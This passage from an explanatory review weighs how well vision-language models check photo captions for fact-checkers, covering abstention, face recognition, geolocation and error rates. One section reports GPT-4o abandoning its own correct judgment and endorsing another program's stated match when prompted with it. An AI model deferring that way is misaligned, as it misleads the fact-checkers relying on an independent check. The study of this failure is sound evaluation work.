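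As a remedy, Yan and colleagues sort the retrieved texts by how well they match the photograph, and the retrieved pictures by how well they match the caption. They report that this makes detectors more robust. But in a sample of 500 claims, the generated material scored about as well as the genuine evidence, so sorting can't reliably rank it below that evidence. Sorting also doesn't establish who published a page first.

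### Checking each name separately

Ni tested a version of SAFE-MR that didn't split posts into separate statements. Macro-F1 across the evidence tests fell from 78.5% to 75.1%, so splitting helped a little.

However, splitting a caption into separate questions doesn't by itself make the final yes more trustworthy. Suppose a caption contains three names, a program accepts it only if the model says yes to all three, and the answers are independent. With Model A, the program would accept 73% of captions with three true names and 49% of captions with one false name. With Model B, it would accept 6% and 2%. The ratio between the two rates is still H ÷ F for both models, and the program would reject many more true captions.

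In *ModalSearcher* (2026), a model proposes who or what is in the picture, a program looks for the Wikipedia article that matches each name, and another model compares the picture with reference images. The system drops any name if there isn't enough evidence to link it to a single article. The image comparison would probably work better for people than for places, because reference photographs improved every model's accuracy on people in news pictures but didn't help with locations.

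### Withholding a verdict

MERIT must label every post as either authentic or misinformation, which causes problems when the picture is inconclusive. It rejected a genuine article about a beached whale because the picture showed a whale but wasn't enough to confirm the beach. "Cannot tell" would have been a better answer. Weak matches between picture and headline caused 61% of MERIT's 103 false alarms.

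SAFE-MR can give that answer when it rates the evidence as too weak. Ni compared it with the usual method, which withholds the model's least confident answers. When each method left 200 of every 1,000 cases for a person to decide, SAFE-MR got 68 of the other 800 wrong and the usual method got 110 wrong. When each left 400 undecided, the errors fell to 33 and 54 of the other 600. Ni had deliberately removed or spoiled evidence in most of the cases, so the results for ordinary posts may differ.

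Confidence is a weak filter partly because a model can assign high confidence to an answer that doesn't depend on the picture. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) gives examples in which three models put more than 99% probability on a wrong answer, and the answer stayed the same after the researchers removed the relevant part of the image. In GeoVerify, most false acceptances had a confidence of at least 0.8. Rescaling the confidence scores doesn't solve this. Ni's rescaling brought them closer to the true accuracy, but exactly as many errors remained among the accepted cases because the order of the cases didn't change.

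Letting the model decide when to decline a question isn't reliable either. *Seeing Isn't Knowing* (2026) asked models about the positions of objects and let them decline to answer. Some of the questions were impossible to answer because something blocked the view. No model scored above 55% on both the share of impossible questions it declined and the share of its refusals that were for impossible questions.

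A cautious filter can also leave few claims to use. *Look Again Before You Abstain* (2026) tested LLaVA-1.5 on 1,440 claims about whether an object was in a picture, half of them false. To keep errors among the accepted claims at or below 5%, a filter could accept only 18% of all claims. Allowing up to 20% errors raised that to 40%. LLaVA-1.5 dates from 2023 and objects are easier than names in some ways, so these figures are only a rough guide to how many claims a cautious filter would reject today.

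### Asking before suggesting a name

A fact-checker can ask the model what a picture shows before revealing the caption. If the model names the caption's city, it can't have copied the name from the question. Such a match could be strong evidence even if the model often fails to name anything. Suppose, using invented figures, that the model names the caption's city in 40% of cases when the caption is right and in 2% when it is wrong. A match is then 20 times as likely with a right caption as with a wrong one, a far higher ratio than for the yes-or-no questions in GeoVerify. The ratio would be much lower if a false caption named the model's most likely wrong guess.

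The closest experimental evidence comes from a test of face matching. In *Foundation versus Domain-specific Models*, Sony, Farmanifard and colleagues (2025) showed GPT-4o 50 pairs of different people that a face-recognition program, AdaFace, had wrongly matched. When they asked neutrally whether the two pictures showed the same person, GPT-4o correctly said no to all 50. When they told it that AdaFace had found a match and asked it to explain why, it rejected only 6. When they used a softer prompt that gave the similarity score and asked for an explanation, it rejected 12.

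GPT-4o often described the differences between the faces correctly and still accepted the match. It also accepted wrong verdicts that two faces didn't match. On 50 pairs that AdaFace had wrongly judged to be different people, GPT-4o was right about all of them when asked the neutral question, but about only 10 when told they didn't match. A chatbot that has been told another program's verdict can't independently check it.

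Those pairs were fairly easy, since some of AdaFace's errors came from badly cropped faces. On 2,000 harder pairs of different people, GPT-4o gave the right answer for 68% and Grok 4 for only 26%, even with a neutral question. Models can still confuse people who look alike when the wording doesn't suggest a match.

Asking a model to name what a picture shows, without suggesting an answer, often fails when the picture contains few clues. Without a hint, Gemini 3.6 Flash placed 92% of GeoHint's legible street photographs within a kilometre of the correct location, but only 47% of the illegible ones. The three weakest models placed 5% to 8% of the illegible ones that accurately. Zhang and Wang classified sites as legible or illegible partly by these same answers, so the true difference is somewhat smaller.

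A model may refuse to identify people in a photograph. Achmann-Denkler, Haim and Wolff (2026), in *Seeing Candidates at Scale*, found that GPT-4o usually declined to name a politician but would check whether a particular politician was in the picture. When a model behaves this way, a user can get an answer only by suggesting a name.

### Handing faces and places to specialist programs

Sony and colleagues compared face-recognition programs with general image models on pictures of 50,000 people. They set the threshold so that each model would mistake one in 10,000 pairs of different people for the same person. AdaFace, a face-recognition program, matched 99.3% of same-person pairs, and BLIP-2, the best general model, matched 50.2%. The researchers compared the models' internal representations of the faces, so BLIP-2 might do better or worse when answering a question in words.

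In the search through 10,000 people, a match from AdaFace would have even odds of being the right person. Those odds are about eleven times better than Gemma 4's, but they still wouldn't justify an accusation, and lookalikes would lower them. AdaFace also needs a well-cropped face. On another dataset, its recognition rate fell from 99.3% to 77.3% when the images included a lot of background around the face.

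Achmann-Denkler and colleagues found a case where the general model did better. They looked for each party's leading candidate in Instagram pictures from German politicians and parties during the 2021 election campaign. On stories, GPT-4o scored a macro-F1 of 0.89 and the face-recognition program FaceNet512 scored 0.74. FaceNet512 found only half the appearances of Annalena Baerbock, the Green candidate. Faces were sometimes masked, distant or blurred by movement, and a general model can use the rest of the picture.

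Using the surroundings to identify someone is an advantage on a party's own account, where its candidate is the person most likely to appear. It could be a disadvantage when a caption falsely names the candidate, because someone else at the candidate's rally would have the same surroundings. A newsroom could use the specialist program for clear faces and treat a general model's answer about an unclear face as a lead.

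Some specialist methods check a photograph's claimed time and place against physical evidence, without having to recognise the scene. Zhang and Wang describe a 2018 method that works out the sun's position from a shadow and compares it with the claimed time and coordinates. It flagged 91.5% of falsified photographs. However, it can't distinguish between floods in neighbouring towns at the same hour and season, and an overcast picture has no usable shadow.

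### Leads for people or a filter at scale

People who support using the models to find leads can accept many errors, because a trained person checks every answer against other evidence. Shopnil and colleagues recommend MERIT for checking posts in batches or assisting human reviewers, not for real-time moderation. Zeng, Tonglet and colleagues (2026) likewise designed their system in *MIC* to show fact-checkers which detail of a picture, such as a flag or a road sign, conflicts with a claim.

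Leads are worth having if they save more time than they take to check. If checking a suggested location takes five minutes and a correct suggestion saves half an hour, the model needs to be right more than one time in six. Good chatbots probably reach that rate on many photographs. The suggestion also has to be easy to check, so "the sign above the second door reads Padang" is more useful than "Indonesia, 95% confident". But a wrong lead can influence the person who receives it, and Ni notes that only a study with real reviewers could show whether such systems make them faster.

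The case for an automatic filter is that false captions spread faster than fact-checkers can respond. Zeng and colleagues point out that checking one AI-generated picture can take hours. Even an imperfect filter might help fact-checkers find the posts that most need checking.

When most captions are true, a filter with MERIT's error rates for mismatched photographs would mostly flag true ones. Suppose a platform receives 100,000 captioned pictures a day, 5% of them with false captions. The filter would flag about 36,000 captions, of which only about 3,500 would be false, and miss another 1,500 false ones. To catch nine in ten false captions and have at least half of its flags be correct, a filter would need an H of at least 95% and an F of at most 10%. None of the three systems comes close overall, but Gemini nearly met both thresholds when the decoys were on another continent, with an H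 of 93.5% and an F of 3.5%. A filter for grossly wrong locations may therefore be feasible sooner than one for all false captions.

A filter that published its confirmations without human review would have to meet a stricter standard. For 99% of its yes answers to be right, H ÷ F would have to be about 25 if a fifth of the claims were false, and 99 if half were false.

Training a model for the task may narrow the gap. Zeng and colleagues trained a small model to find details in AI-edited news pictures that conflicted with a claim. Its macro-F1 reached 95%, or 90% when the inserted details were of kinds it hadn't seen in training. Models without this training scored between 39% and 64%. But every conflicting picture in the test was AI-edited and every matching one was genuine, so the model could have learned to recognise the editing, which wouldn't help if a claim about one flood came with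 an unaltered photograph of another.
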